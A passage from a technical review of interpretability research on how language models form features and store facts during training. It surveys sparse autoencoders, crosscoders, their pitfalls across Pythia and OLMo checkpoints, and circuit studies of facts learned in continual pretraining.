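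The researchers compared ten model sizes, from 14 million to 12 billion weights, by rotating each smaller model's vectors to fit those of the largest. Fewer than 5% of the features were active in models below 200 million weights, but about 95% were active at 410 million. The researchers attribute this jump to the capacity a model needs to store such concepts. It may instead come from how well the rotation worked, since others found features for concepts in Pythia-160M using SAEs trained on that model.

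### One dictionary carried through training

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) introduced SAE-Track in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*. They train an SAE on the first checkpoint and start each later SAE from the weights of the previous one, which gives features a common numbering across checkpoints. In one run on Pythia-410M, the first SAE needed 300 million tokens and each later one only 5 or 15 million.

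At step 0, the SAE already contained features that responded to one particular token, such as "century". Features that represent concepts appeared later, including one for user authentication that responded to both "authentication" and "getRole()". Some features became more specific. One responded to every use of "firm" at first but only to the business sense by the end. Xu and colleagues found similar patterns in Pythia models with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters and in two GPT-2 models.

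They measured how far each feature had formed with

progress = average similarity of the feature's 25 examples − average similarity of random examples

A feature's progress at a checkpoint measures how much more similar the model's activation vectors are across 25 examples of the feature than across random examples. The 25 examples are the tokens in context that activate the feature most strongly at the final checkpoint. If their average cosine similarity is 0.7 at some checkpoint and that of random examples is 0.4, progress is 0.3. Progress was high from the start for token features and rose gradually for concept features. Only the choice of examples depends on an SAE, so a rise in progress is fairly direct evidence of a change in the model. But because the examples come from the final checkpoint, progress can't reveal features that the model formed and later lost.

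Xu and colleagues also found that a feature's direction keeps changing after its meaning has settled, which is a good reason to match features by their activity. Stecher and colleagues report the same for their persistent features, though they had selected those features for stable activity.

A dictionary that starts from the previous one may keep old features only because it started with them. Xu and colleagues tested for this by starting with the final checkpoint and working backwards, and they found the same overall pattern. This result supports the average trend but not the history of each feature. Some features also changed their meaning while keeping their number, so features with the same number at different checkpoints may not be the same feature.

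### Features in untrained models

The token features at step 0 reflect a more general problem, which is that SAE features can seem interpretable even when the model is untrained. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights and on versions of the same models with random weights. A language model wrote an explanation for each of 100 features per SAE, then used the explanation to predict which tokens activated the feature. The scores were often similar for trained and random models, especially in the larger sizes. Similarly, in Stecher and colleagues' data, Pythia-160M has 3,327 live features at step 0, slightly more than at step 1,000.

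An untrained transformer still gives each token its own vector, and its random layers preserve much of the difference between tokens. When Heap and colleagues replaced the vectors with new random numbers each time a token appeared, the scores fell to near chance. A feature that responds to "Paris" may therefore reflect only which word is present, not anything the model has learned about the city.

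Heap and colleagues found that in trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in random models they stayed tied to one or a few. They don't conclude that SAEs find nothing in trained models. A study of training could track the range of tokens that features respond to, along with the number of interpretable features.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), the language model was trained but parts of the SAE were random. Some SAEs had to keep their feature directions close to random starting points. These scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs, and did about as well when used to edit the model's output. However, they could still learn a good deal, because "close" meant a cosine of at least 0.8, which allows a cosine of up to 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to the starting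 point.

Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more frequent than others. Four types of SAE explained 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth, top-k, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were frequent ones. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) predict this from theory in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*. If each feature is either present or absent, an SAE with room for *N* features does best by learning the *N* most frequent. A feature for a rare fact may therefore be missing from the dictionary even though the model represents the fact.

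A property that varies along several dimensions can make this worse. An SAE can cover a circle of possible values with four features or with dozens, and the extra ones slightly reduce its loss. In one simulation by Michaud and colleagues, a dictionary of 100 million features found only 3 million distinct features because most of the rest covered a single property. They leave open whether this happens in real models. If it does, the number of features for a property could grow between two checkpoints even if the model still represents it the same way.

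### Different random seeds

The features an SAE learns also depend on its random initialization. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, using the same data but different seeds. Only 30% of the features were shared. If those SAEs had come from two checkpoints, it would have looked as though 70% of the model's features had been replaced between them.

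The disagreement may matter less than one would expect from this number. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that the features that recur across seeds carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The others mostly respond to rare surface forms and have little effect individually. They also lie in regions of activation space that do recur, so different SAEs seem to divide the same region in different ways. This is only partly reassuring for studies of facts, because a feature for a single fact would also respond to rare text and so may not recur. Comparing whole regions could show that the model's representation is stable, but a region may cover many facts.

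### Very large activations

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in several models the features with the largest ablation effects were less reproducible than features in general. Of the top 50 such features, only 9% recurred with another seed in Pythia-160M, and only 10% did in Pythia-1.4B and 6.9B. Across whole dictionaries in the most affected models, 47% to 63% of features recurred.

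The cause is a few extremely large activations, which make the vectors vary mostly along one direction. In the middle layer of these Pythia models, that direction accounts for 93% to 96% of the variance. A top-k SAE can reconstruct it in many ways. For example, the vector (10, 0) is 10 times (1, 0), but it is also 6.25 times (0.8, 0.6) plus 6.25 times (0.8, −0.6), because the second entries cancel. SAEs trained with different seeds learn different sets of such features. Removing the first feature of the pair leaves (5, −3.75), and the −3.75 may damage the model's output even though the second entry of the original vector was 0. The feature then looks important mainly because of how the SAE happened to split the vector.

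Large activations also inflate the usual measure of reconstruction quality. If the main direction accounts for a share *w* of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

unexplained share of the remaining variance ≈ unexplained share of all variance / (1 − *w*)

With *w* = 0.934, as in Pythia-160M, an SAE that appears to explain 99% of the variance leaves about 15% of the rest unexplained.

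This could create false trends in studies of training, because the large activations also change between checkpoints. In layer 5 of Pythia-160M, Stecher and colleagues measured a maximum activation of 292 at step 10,000, 624 at step 40,000 and 290 at the end of training. Their ablation results may also include some damage from broken cancellations, since they used top-k SAEs on the same model.

To fix this, Delisle and Tan remove the main direction before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, 73% to 99.5% of the 50 most important features then recurred. Penalizing the size of the code also helped, raising the share in GPT-2 from 6% to 95%. SAE-Track uses such a penalty instead of the top-k rule, so this problem probably affects it less. But with the main direction removed, the share across whole dictionaries was still only 44% to 68%, so differences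 between seeds remain a problem for most features.

### Separating changes in the model from changes in the dictionary

The most useful control is to train at least two SAEs with different seeds at every checkpoint, using the same text and amount of training. Suppose two SAEs trained at step 80,000 match on 60% of their live features, as do two trained at step 120,000, while SAEs from different steps match on 55%. Between the two steps, 45% of features fail to match, but 40% would have failed to match even if the model had not changed. A feature is more likely to be new if it appears in every SAE at the later checkpoint and in none at the earlier one. A single dictionary shared by all checkpoints would remove the need to match features between them, but it would need the same test with several seeds.

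Researchers should also include the untrained model, remove the dominant direction, and check important changes without an SAE, as Stecher and colleagues did for the last layer of Pythia-160M. In a study of facts, the text used to train and compare the SAEs would have to mention the chosen subjects often enough for the SAEs to learn features for them and for those features to count as alive. Ablations at each checkpoint could then test whether removing a feature for France lowers the probability of "Paris" more than removing an equally active feature for another country.

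## Following one set of features through training with crosscoders

Researchers who train a separate SAE at each checkpoint then have to work out which features correspond across checkpoints. A crosscoder removes this step by learning one set of features for all the checkpoints. Lindsey and colleagues introduced crosscoders in 2024 to compare layers and models, and others have since adapted them to follow features through pretraining.

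### A shared code with separate decoders

To train a crosscoder, researchers run the same text through every checkpoint and record the activations in one layer. Let *a*ₜ be the activation vector at checkpoint *t* for a given token.

1. Each checkpoint has its own encoder. The crosscoder adds up what the encoders produce and applies a function σ that sets weak values to zero, which gives a single sparse code: *f* = σ(sum over *t* of *W*_enc,ₜ *a*ₜ + *b*_enc).
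2. Each checkpoint also has its own decoder, which reconstructs that checkpoint's vector from the shared code: *â*ₜ = *W*_dec,ₜ *f* + *b*_dec,ₜ.
3. Training minimises the sum over *t* of ‖*a*ₜ − *â*ₜ‖² + λ × (sum over *t* and *i* of Ω(*f*ᵢ ‖*d*ᵢ,ₜ‖)).

Here *d*ᵢ,ₜ is the decoder vector of feature *i* at checkpoint *t*, and its length ‖*d*ᵢ,ₜ‖ is the decoder norm. The number λ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty, and Ω is an increasing function. The simplest choice, Ω(*u*) = *u*, gives the L1 penalty. Without the decoder norm in the penalty, the crosscoder could lower the penalty without changing its reconstructions by halving every value in the code and doubling every decoder vector.

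A feature that is absent from a checkpoint should get a decoder norm near zero there. Suppose a baseball feature has a code value of 5 on some token, but an early checkpoint doesn't represent baseball. If the feature's decoder norm at that checkpoint were 0.4, the crosscoder would add a spurious vector of length 2 to the early reconstruction. This would raise the squared error by about 4 and an L1 penalty by 2λ, and a norm of zero avoids both increases.

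To compare two checkpoints, researchers often compute a feature's relative norm, which is its norm at the second checkpoint divided by the sum of its norms at both. Norms of 0.2 and 0.8 give a relative norm of 0.8 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.8. A value of 0 means the feature exists only at the first checkpoint, 0.5 means it is equally strong at both, and 1 means it exists only at the second.

Because all checkpoints share one set of feature activations, late checkpoints help determine which tokens activate a feature. The feature's decoder norm at an early checkpoint reflects how much of the model's activations at that checkpoint the crosscoder can predict from the feature's activity. A feature that responds mainly to the word "Paris" can therefore have a sizeable norm even in an untrained model, because that model already gives the token its own vector.

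In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) checked the decoder norm against linear probes. For each of the 6,144 features in a small crosscoder, they trained a probe at every checkpoint to predict from that checkpoint's activations whether the feature was active. The probe's loss tended to be lower where the decoder norm was higher, with an average correlation of −0.87. So the norm is a reasonable measure of how decodable a feature is at a checkpoint, but like a probe, it doesn't show that the model uses the feature.

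### From step 0 to step 143,000 in Pythia

Ge and colleagues trained their main crosscoders on the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. They used 32 of the 154 published checkpoints, including all 20 before step 10,000. The crosscoder's size limits how many checkpoints it can cover, since every feature needs an encoder vector and a decoder vector for each checkpoint. With 98,304 features, the largest crosscoder for Pythia-160M has about 4.8 billion weights, 30 times as many as the model. The crosscoders reconstructed the activations about as well as SAEs trained on each checkpoint separately.

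Most features followed one of two patterns. Some were already present in the untrained model, dropped suddenly and recovered around step 128, then slowly faded. These tend to respond to specific tokens, like the features that Heap and colleagues found in random transformers. The others mostly began to form around step 1,000 and peaked at various later points, some abruptly and some gradually.

Once formed, most of these later features stayed above a decoder norm of 0.3 for more than 60% of the checkpoints. That is close to the maximum for a feature that forms at step 1,000, because 11 of the 32 checkpoints come before that step. Stecher and colleagues, who matched separate SAEs, found only about 50 features in Pythia-160M that persisted through most of their checkpoints. Much of this difference is probably due to the methods, since separately trained SAEs often learn different features, whereas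 crosscoder training favors reusing a feature wherever it helps with reconstruction.

Feature directions also changed sharply around step 1,000. In Pythia-160M, a feature's decoder vectors before and after this point were almost perpendicular on average, and the vectors rotated only gradually afterward. Ge and colleagues describe this as a turning point for most features. However, they measured it on features that emerge during training, whose decoder vectors are very small before step 1,000. The directions of these small vectors may be largely noise, and two random directions in a 768-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. Pythia also has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, so the change could have started well before step 1,000.

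In Pythia-6.9B, Ge and colleagues used simple rules to pick out three kinds of feature:

- Previous-token features respond to whatever token follows a particular word. The 230 that they found arose mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000.
- Induction features respond when a token that appeared earlier in the text occurs again, and help to predict that the same token will follow it as before. There were 827, and most arose between steps 10,000 and 100,000.
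- Context-sensitive features are active throughout certain kinds of text. There were 822, with timing similar to that of the induction features.

It makes sense that previous-token features come first, because induction heads rely on other heads that record which token came before.

To test more generally whether complex features form later, Ge and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 rate the complexity of 100 randomly chosen emergent features from 1 (a single word) to 5 (a theme across varied contexts). Features rated more complex tended to peak later (correlation 0.309, *p* = 0.002), but complexity accounted for less than 10% of the variance in timing.

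Dating features this way can also mislead because a crosscoder may split one concept into several features that exist at different times. In the largest Pythia-160M crosscoder, several features responded to long passages of repeated text, and at least three of them existed in non-overlapping periods of training. Anyone following just one of them would see it suddenly appear and disappear, although the model represented repeated text throughout. Ge and colleagues found three such features in a crosscoder with 6,144 features and eight in the one with 98,304, so larger dictionaries seem to divide the same concept into more periods. They report that this is rare and mainly affects features active in many contexts.

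### Features for grammar and name-tracking

A feature's decoder norm can rise without affecting the model's behavior. Ge and colleagues therefore estimated how much each feature in Pythia-160M contributed to three kinds of task: making a verb agree with its subject, completing a repeated pattern, and the name task with John and Mary. For the agreement and name tasks, they applied attribution patching to the features' values, averaging the gradient over ten points between the original prompt and an altered one.

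One grammar task used sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", in which a phrase separates the subject from the verb. Features for plural nouns became important first. Later, a feature that responds to compound subjects and phrases after a noun became important, as did two that respond to the end of such a phrase. These three replaced one another as the largest contributor, much like the attention heads that Tigges and colleagues followed.

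Ge and colleagues then ranked the features by their average contribution over all checkpoints and tested the ranking by removing either the top features or all the others. In the grammar tasks, removing a few dozen top features was enough to disrupt performance, and keeping only a few dozen preserved much of it. In the task with John and Mary, removing the top features also hurt performance, but keeping only those features did not restore it. Ge and colleagues suggest that the top features distinguish the two names, but that the task also needs features that can't be found by comparing the prompts, because they behave the same in both.

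### A statistical phase before the features

If most features form only from about step 1,000, something else must explain the fast drop in loss before then. Ge and colleagues propose that the model first learns simple statistics of the text. They compared the model's predictions with how often each token occurs overall and how often it follows any given token. In both comparisons, the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions match, fell quickly to a low value. Over the same period, the loss approached the lowest values a model could reach using only these frequencies.

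A model at this stage could complete "Los" with "Angeles" but couldn't use "France" to complete "The capital of France is". Similarly, Zucchet and colleagues' small models learned which values go with each attribute before they learned anything about individual people.

The crosscoder provides further evidence for a second phase. Ge and colleagues estimated how much of the activation space each feature has to itself at a given checkpoint:

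*D*ᵢ = ‖*d*ᵢ‖² / (sum over *j* of (*d̂*ᵢ · *d*ⱼ)²)

Here *d̂*ᵢ is *d*ᵢ scaled to length 1. Two perpendicular features of equal length each get a value of 1, so they occupy two dimensions. If they point in the same direction, each gets 0.5, so together they occupy one. In both Pythia models, the total over all features fell and then rose around the turning point. In Pythia-160M, it eventually reached about 70% of the available dimensions. Ge and colleagues interpret this as the model compressing its initial features to make room for new ones.

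The two phases fit the data, but the boundary may be less sharp than it looks. Almost two-thirds of the checkpoints used to train the crosscoder come from step 1,000 or later, so most of what it learns to reconstruct is from the second phase. Learning a feature for a representation that existed only briefly before step 1,000 would do little to lower the crosscoder's loss, so it might not learn one.

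### From word endings to grammatical classes

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used fewer checkpoints and chose them at points where accuracy on subject-verb agreement jumped or the middle-layer activations changed a lot. In Pythia-1B, accuracy rose from about 50%, which is chance, to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens. They trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on pairs and triplets of checkpoints, such as Pythia-1B at 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. They did the same for OLMo-1B and the multilingual BLOOM-1B.

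To find out when each feature matters for the task, they introduced the relative indirect effect. A feature's indirect effect is how far the model's preference for the correct verb form falls when the feature's value is zero. Bayazit and colleagues estimated this from gradients and then calculated, for each checkpoint,

relative indirect effect = |effect at this checkpoint| / (sum of |effects| at all compared checkpoints)

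If removing a feature lowers the preference by 0.2, 0.6 and 1.2 nats at three checkpoints, its relative effects are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The measure ignores the sign of the effect, so a feature that helps at one checkpoint and does equal harm at another gets the same relative effects as one that helps equally at both.

They tested the relative indirect effect by removing the ten most important features for each task, one at a time, and comparing the damage at two checkpoints. The rank correlation between this comparison and the relative indirect effect averaged 0.95 in both Pythia and OLMo. For the relative decoder norm, the average was 0.79 in Pythia and 0.84 in OLMo, but the correlation was only 0.32 in one Pythia comparison, so a change in decoder norm can be a poor guide to when a feature matters for a particular task. The high correlations for the indirect effect mainly confirm that the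 gradients estimate it well, because both quantities measure the effect of removing the same feature.

The table gives the relative indirect effects of some of the features in Pythia-1B.

| What the feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens | 286 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ending "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns, mostly for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
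| Names and titles of several words | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.77 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Bayazit and colleagues conclude that the model first develops features that detect particular tokens, then ones that detect grammatical classes. New features kept becoming important after 4 billion tokens, although accuracy had levelled off. In BLOOM, features shared by several languages replaced separate features for English or French. Languages written in the Latin alphabet shared more of their top ten features at the end of training than earlier, while Hindi and Arabic shared fewer.

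The trend has exceptions. A feature for "woman" and one for "man" mattered at the first and last of the three checkpoints but much less in between. In OLMo, a feature for nouns formed from verbs mattered only at the earliest of three checkpoints, at 4 billion tokens, while in Pythia a feature of this kind became important late. The researchers labelled the features themselves, without seeing the relative effects, and found no clear meaning for many of them.

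The crosscoder also captured the late model less well. When Bayazit and colleagues replaced Pythia's activations with the reconstructions from this triplet, the loss rose by 0.03 nats at 1 billion tokens, 0.16 at 4 billion and 0.54 at 286 billion. The features therefore left out more of what the model computed at the end of training, which could include rare or specialised knowledge.

### Shared features that look specific to one checkpoint

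The sparsity penalty can push a feature's decoder norm to zero even when the feature is present, so a zero norm doesn't prove that the feature is absent. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) identifies two ways this happens with an L1 penalty. The paper compares a base model with its chat version, but the same mathematics applies to two checkpoints.

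They call the first problem complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature's code value is 1, and its true contribution has a length of 0.2 at an early checkpoint and 0.8 at a late one. If λ is 0.5, the crosscoder chooses the early norm *n* that minimises

(0.2 − *n*)² + 0.5*n*

For positive *n*, this is smallest as *n* approaches zero, so the early norm becomes 0. The same calculation gives 0.55 for the late norm. The relative norm is then 1 instead of 0.8, and the feature looks new at the late checkpoint even though it already had a quarter of its late strength at the early one.

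The other problem is latent decoupling, in which different features reconstruct the same concept in the two models. One shared feature with a code value of 1 and decoder norms of 1 in both models has a penalty of 1 × (1 + 1) = 2. Two separate features with the same code value, each with a norm of 1 in one model and 0 in the other, also have a total penalty of 2. The L1 penalty therefore doesn't favor the shared feature, although using one feature instead of two saves space in the dictionary. When a crosscoder compares checkpoints, a concept that the model represents throughout could look like one feature disappearing and another forming.

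Minder and colleagues propose a test called latent scaling. For a feature that appears to be specific to the chat model, they find the factor β that scales its contribution to best fit the base model's activations. They do the same for the chat model, then divide the base model's β by the chat model's. A ratio near 0 supports the claim that the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. To distinguish shrinkage from decoupling, they apply the test separately to the part of the base activations that the crosscoder reconstructs and to the part it misses. Shrinkage leaves the feature's information in the missed part, while decoupling leaves it in the reconstruction.

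They also recommend replacing the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features across a batch of text and doesn't penalise decoder norms directly. BatchTopK also discourages duplicates, because two features for one concept use up two of the limited places when one would be enough.

In Gemma 2 2B, the L1 crosscoder produced 3,176 features that seemed specific to the chat model, but most failed the latent-scaling test, whereas most of those from the BatchTopK crosscoder passed. Minder and colleagues then added groups of features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how much closer the output came to the chat model's own. Over the first few tokens of a response, the half of the BatchTopK features ranked most chat-specific by norm closed 50% of the gap, compared with 6% for the other half. In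 the L1 crosscoder, ranking by norm did not help find the features that mattered. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) also uses BatchTopK, to compare models from different families.

The cut-off for calling a feature specific depends on the formula too. Minder and colleagues' version of the relative norm is

½ × (1 + (second norm − first norm) / larger norm)

For norms of 0.2 and 0.8, this gives 0.875. They call a feature specific to the chat model if it scores above 0.9, which corresponds to 0.83 on the simpler scale.

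Bayazit and colleagues used the L1 penalty, so some of their features may have been present at more checkpoints than they seem. The relative indirect effect doesn't correct for this, because a feature whose decoder norm has shrunk to zero at a checkpoint has no measurable effect there. This problem could more easily explain the values close to 0 or 1 in their table than the gradual transitions. Latent scaling could test those extreme values.

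Ge and colleagues used a penalty that levels off for strong contributions, which protects them from shrinkage. The penalty still rises steeply near zero, so it could remove a feature that is just starting to form and make the feature seem to appear later and more suddenly than it did. The penalty is also the same for one feature at two checkpoints as for two features at one checkpoint each, which may be why their larger dictionaries divided repeated text among more features.

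### A shared dictionary for the output matrix

The methods described so far look for features in activations. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, applied a crosscoder to weights instead. They studied the output matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. A token's score is the dot product of its row *w* with the final internal vector *h*, so the score can change between checkpoints for three reasons:

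change in score = Δ*h* · *w* + *h* · Δ*w* + Δ*h* · Δ*w*

The internal vector, the output row, or both may have changed. Testing only the model's answers can't distinguish these cases.

He and colleagues fitted one dictionary to the rows of all tokens at 32 checkpoints, which requires no text. Each token has one code shared across the checkpoints, and each feature has a separate decoder vector for each checkpoint. A feature represents a group of tokens whose rows share a direction. They did this for three sizes of Pythia and for OLMo 2 7B.

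In all three Pythia models, the output matrix changed most between steps 512 and about 1,600, or 0.4% to 1.1% of the way through training. In Pythia-160M, broad categories of words such as animals became decodable from the matrix's rows by step 1,000. OLMo 2's output matrix changed most at 1% to 3% of the first training stage, but this peak was not clearly distinguishable from chance. The histories of individual features were less reliable. In Pythia-1B, 24% of the features peaked early and then decayed, but that share fell to 0.02% when the researchers left out checkpoints before step 256.

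During this early period, the model can represent information that its outputs don't yet reflect. By step 512 of Pythia-6.9B's training, a probe on the final internal vector could classify a sentence's subject as singular or plural almost perfectly, while the model's choice of verb was still at chance. This suggests that some grammatical information exists before Ge and colleagues' feature phase begins, although they examined a middle layer rather than the last.

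He and colleagues then tried decoding early internal vectors with output matrices from other checkpoints. For example, after "The keys to the cabinet", Pythia-1B at step 1,000 gives "is" a higher probability than "are", but applying the final output matrix to the same internal vector reverses the order. On a larger set of such sentences, the final matrix raised accuracy from 80% to 92.5%. Eight features of the dictionary accounted for nearly all of this ability, and removing them reduced accuracy to chance. But when He and colleagues first rotated the final matrix to align it with the early one, accuracy was only 57%, so the improvement depends on how the two matrices are oriented. With this alignment, the matrix from step 1,000 still predicted the next token better than the model's own matrix when applied to vectors from steps 256 and 512.

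A training experiment gives more direct evidence that the output matrix lags behind. He and colleagues trained models with 31 million weights that differed only in how fast the output matrix learned. Its features typically peaked at step 64 with the normal learning rate, step 32 with four times that rate, and step 128 with a quarter of it. The gap between what a probe could decode and what the model predicted also closed later in the model whose output matrix learned slowest. The final losses differed by at most 0.06 nats. The experiment included only one model per setting, and the output matrix made up 42% of the weights, compared with about 10% in Pythia-1B.

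This lag probably matters less for facts than for grammar. Pythia's output matrix finishes its main reorganisation after about 3.4 billion tokens, whereas the first OLMo checkpoints studied by Hakimi and colleagues and by Merullo and colleagues come after 20 and 41 billion tokens respectively. OLMo may reorganise later than Pythia, but a slow-developing output matrix is still more likely to distort the dates assigned to the earliest facts than to those learned later.

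### Crosscoders and individual facts

Very little of this work concerns individual facts. Ge and colleagues, Bayazit and colleagues, and He and colleagues tested grammar, name-tracking, repeated patterns and simple number comparisons, but none tested whether a feature represents a fact such as (France, capital, Paris). The closest features are probably Bayazit and colleagues' detectors for multi-word names, but they selected these for their effect on verb agreement. Minder and colleagues found a feature in the chat model that activates when a user states something false. It may depend on factual knowledge, but it doesn't show where or when the model learned any particular fact.

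Decoder norms may also be the wrong measure for facts. A feature for France could have the same norm before and after the model learns the country's capital. The direction of its decoder vector would change instead, perhaps to include information about Paris, or later layers would respond to the feature differently. Researchers could detect this by measuring the relative indirect effect with factual prompts. If removing the France feature lowered the probability of "Paris" much more at a late checkpoint than at an early one, while its norm stayed the same, the model would probably have attached the capital to a feature it already had.

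Updated facts raise a similar difficulty. If a footballer changes clubs and the model learns the new one, a feature for the player may stay active on the same text and keep a decoder vector of the same length. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) uses crosscoders to follow how decoder vectors change as a model learns a sequence of tasks, and the same approach could be tried with individual facts learned in sequence. But Minder and colleagues point out that a crosscoder can't distinguish a newly learned feature from an old one that has started to respond to different text. A feature that appears when the model learns the new club could be either.

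## Facts learned after pretraining and why some can only be repeated

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a pretrained model on the sentence "Mara Voss was born in Lyon", about an invented person. The model soon completes "Mara Voss was born in" with "Lyon", and it learned during pretraining that Lyon is in France. But when a user asks which country Voss comes from, the model may answer "Canada" because it fails to combine the two facts.

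Unlike a small model trained from scratch, a pretrained model already has attention patterns for recall, so it should only need to connect new facts to them. Some researchers have studied this by following the model's circuits while it trains on new text, and others by testing what stops a model from using facts it has memorised.

### Recall circuits for new facts

In *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025) studied continual pretraining in four models with 124 million to 1.3 billion weights: GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Medium, TinyLlama and Phi-1.5. The new text was about 133,000 short biographies of 50,000 people, with 1 to 27 per person. Most of the people were invented. The others had the names of real celebrities but invented birth dates, cities, majors, universities and employers.

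At successive checkpoints, Ou and colleagues extracted circuits as follows:

1. Take 300 prompts such as "[name] works for the company of", and pair each with a prompt that contains a different name of the same length.
2. Estimate the importance of every connection between components with attribution patching, averaging the gradient over five points between the two prompts.
3. Keep a fixed number of the most important connections, enough to preserve over 70% of the model's performance. In GPT-2 Small, this was 8,000 out of 32,491.
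4. Run the circuit by itself on other prompts, and count how often the first token of the right answer is among its ten most likely tokens.

Ou and colleagues found that the models learned facts about celebrities more easily than facts about invented people, both when they tested the circuits and when they tested the whole models. They conclude that new facts are easier to learn if they relate to existing knowledge. But a celebrity's invented employer has no real connection to what the model knows about that person, and may contradict it. Many of the invented names are also easy to confuse, because they combine first, middle and last names from shared lists and so have parts in common. The result may only mean that a model attaches facts more easily to a name it already recognises.

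The circuits also performed better on people with more biographies. But a circuit found using people with only one biography worked about as well on frequently mentioned people as one found using the frequently mentioned people themselves. Ou and colleagues infer that the connections for rare facts are adequate, but that the model has not represented those facts well enough.

### From formation to optimisation

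To measure how concentrated a circuit is, Ou and colleagues divide each connection's importance by the total importance, which gives its share *P*(*e*). They then calculate the circuit's entropy:

*H* = −(sum over connections of *P*(*e*) log *P*(*e*))

Four connections with equal shares have an entropy of 1.39 (using natural logarithms). If one has a share of 85% and the others 5% each, the entropy is 0.59.

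Entropy fell throughout training, quickly at first and then more slowly. The slowdown began at epoch 7 in GPT-2 Small, epoch 4 in GPT-2 Medium and epoch 1 in the other two models (an epoch is one pass through the training text). Around the same time, the circuits' overlap with the final circuit began to rise more slowly. Ou and colleagues call the phase before the slowdown "formation" and the phase after it "optimisation".

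A curve that levels off is weak evidence of two phases, and circuits naturally come to resemble the final one as training approaches its end. Ou and colleagues ran a more convincing test on GPT-2 Small. They took the sets of connections found at the first checkpoint, just before the turning point, just after it, and at the last checkpoint, and tested each set with the weights of every checkpoint. All four sets improved only after the turning point, but the two later sets ended up performing 54% better on average than the two earlier ones. Both the change of connections around the turning point and the later changes in the weights therefore seem to matter.

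Ou and colleagues also argue that circuits develop from deep layers to shallow ones. They tracked two kinds of attention head. Mover heads draw at least ten times more of their effect on the output from the subject's tokens than from the relation's, and relation heads do the reverse. During circuit formation in the GPT-2 models, mover heads appeared and relation heads declined, mainly in the middle and deeper layers. Both then stabilised while performance kept rising. They infer that the model first learns to extract attributes, and that its lower layers then enrich the subject's vector.

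They didn't measure this enrichment, though, and the later improvement could come from weights anywhere in the circuit. It is also unclear whether extraction develops first, because a head can act as a mover only if there is something to move. GPT-2 can already recall some facts, so it presumably had heads that attended to names from the start. If the lower layers begin to add a person's employer to the vector at the name, such a head will start to contribute to the answer and count as a new mover head, even if its own weights haven't changed. Researchers could test the order by putting either the lower or the upper layers of a late checkpoint into an early one and comparing how much each exchange improves recall.

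### Interference between similar concepts

Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?*, followed circuits for concepts instead of people. They took 1,000 concepts such as "dog" from existing datasets, along with facts such as that a dog can run, and gave each concept an invented name. They trained GPT-2 Large and three newer models with one to eight billion weights on these facts, and then on invented biographies. For each fact, they calculated

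learning = score after the first stage − score before it

forgetting = score after the first stage − score after the second stage

The score is the correct answer's logit, the raw number that the softmax turns into a probability. If it rises from 2 to 14 and then falls to 6, learning is 12 and forgetting is 8. A concept's learning and forgetting are the averages of these values over its facts.

Each concept's circuit was the smallest set of top-ranked connections that preserved 70% of the model's performance. A circuit's density is its number of connections divided by the maximum possible number. In GPT-2 Large, density had a rank correlation of 0.45 with learning and 0.46 with forgetting. In the other models, the correlations were 0.33 to 0.40 for learning and 0.39 to 0.42 for forgetting. Density rose and levelled off in the first stage, then rose briefly and declined in the second.

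These correlations are moderate, and they don't establish that a dense circuit makes a concept easier to learn or to forget. Yao and colleagues also report that concepts with larger gains have larger losses, but this is partly because both measures include the score after the first stage. A concept that happens to score high at that point will tend to have high values for both.

Circuit density seems to have some practical value as a predictor. In another experiment, GPT-2 Large first learned recent real-world facts and then trained on biographies. Accuracy on the recent facts was 22.5% after replaying the original text for 1% of the concepts, chosen for the density of their circuits, compared with 11.8% when the concepts were chosen at random and 1.9% without replay. At a replay rate of 50%, the advantage of choosing by density over choosing at random shrank to 4 percentage points.

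The experiment on interference gives causal evidence because Yao and colleagues varied which other concepts the model learned alongside each target concept. These were the 100 most similar concepts, 100 moderately similar ones or the 100 least similar. In GPT-2 Large, the average probability of the right answers about the target was 0.58 with the most similar concepts, 0.67 with the moderately similar ones and 0.76 with the least similar. Two of the newer models showed the same order with smaller differences.

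In the eight-billion-weight model, the three conditions gave almost equal results (0.85, 0.86 and 0.87). Yao and colleagues found a clear difference only when they used the 20 most and least similar concepts and repeated their texts more often. That gap was largest in the middle of training and narrowed later, so similar concepts mainly seem to slow learning in this model. The circuits of similar concepts also tended to overlap more consistently. This might explain the interference, but Yao and colleagues did not test it by changing the overlap.

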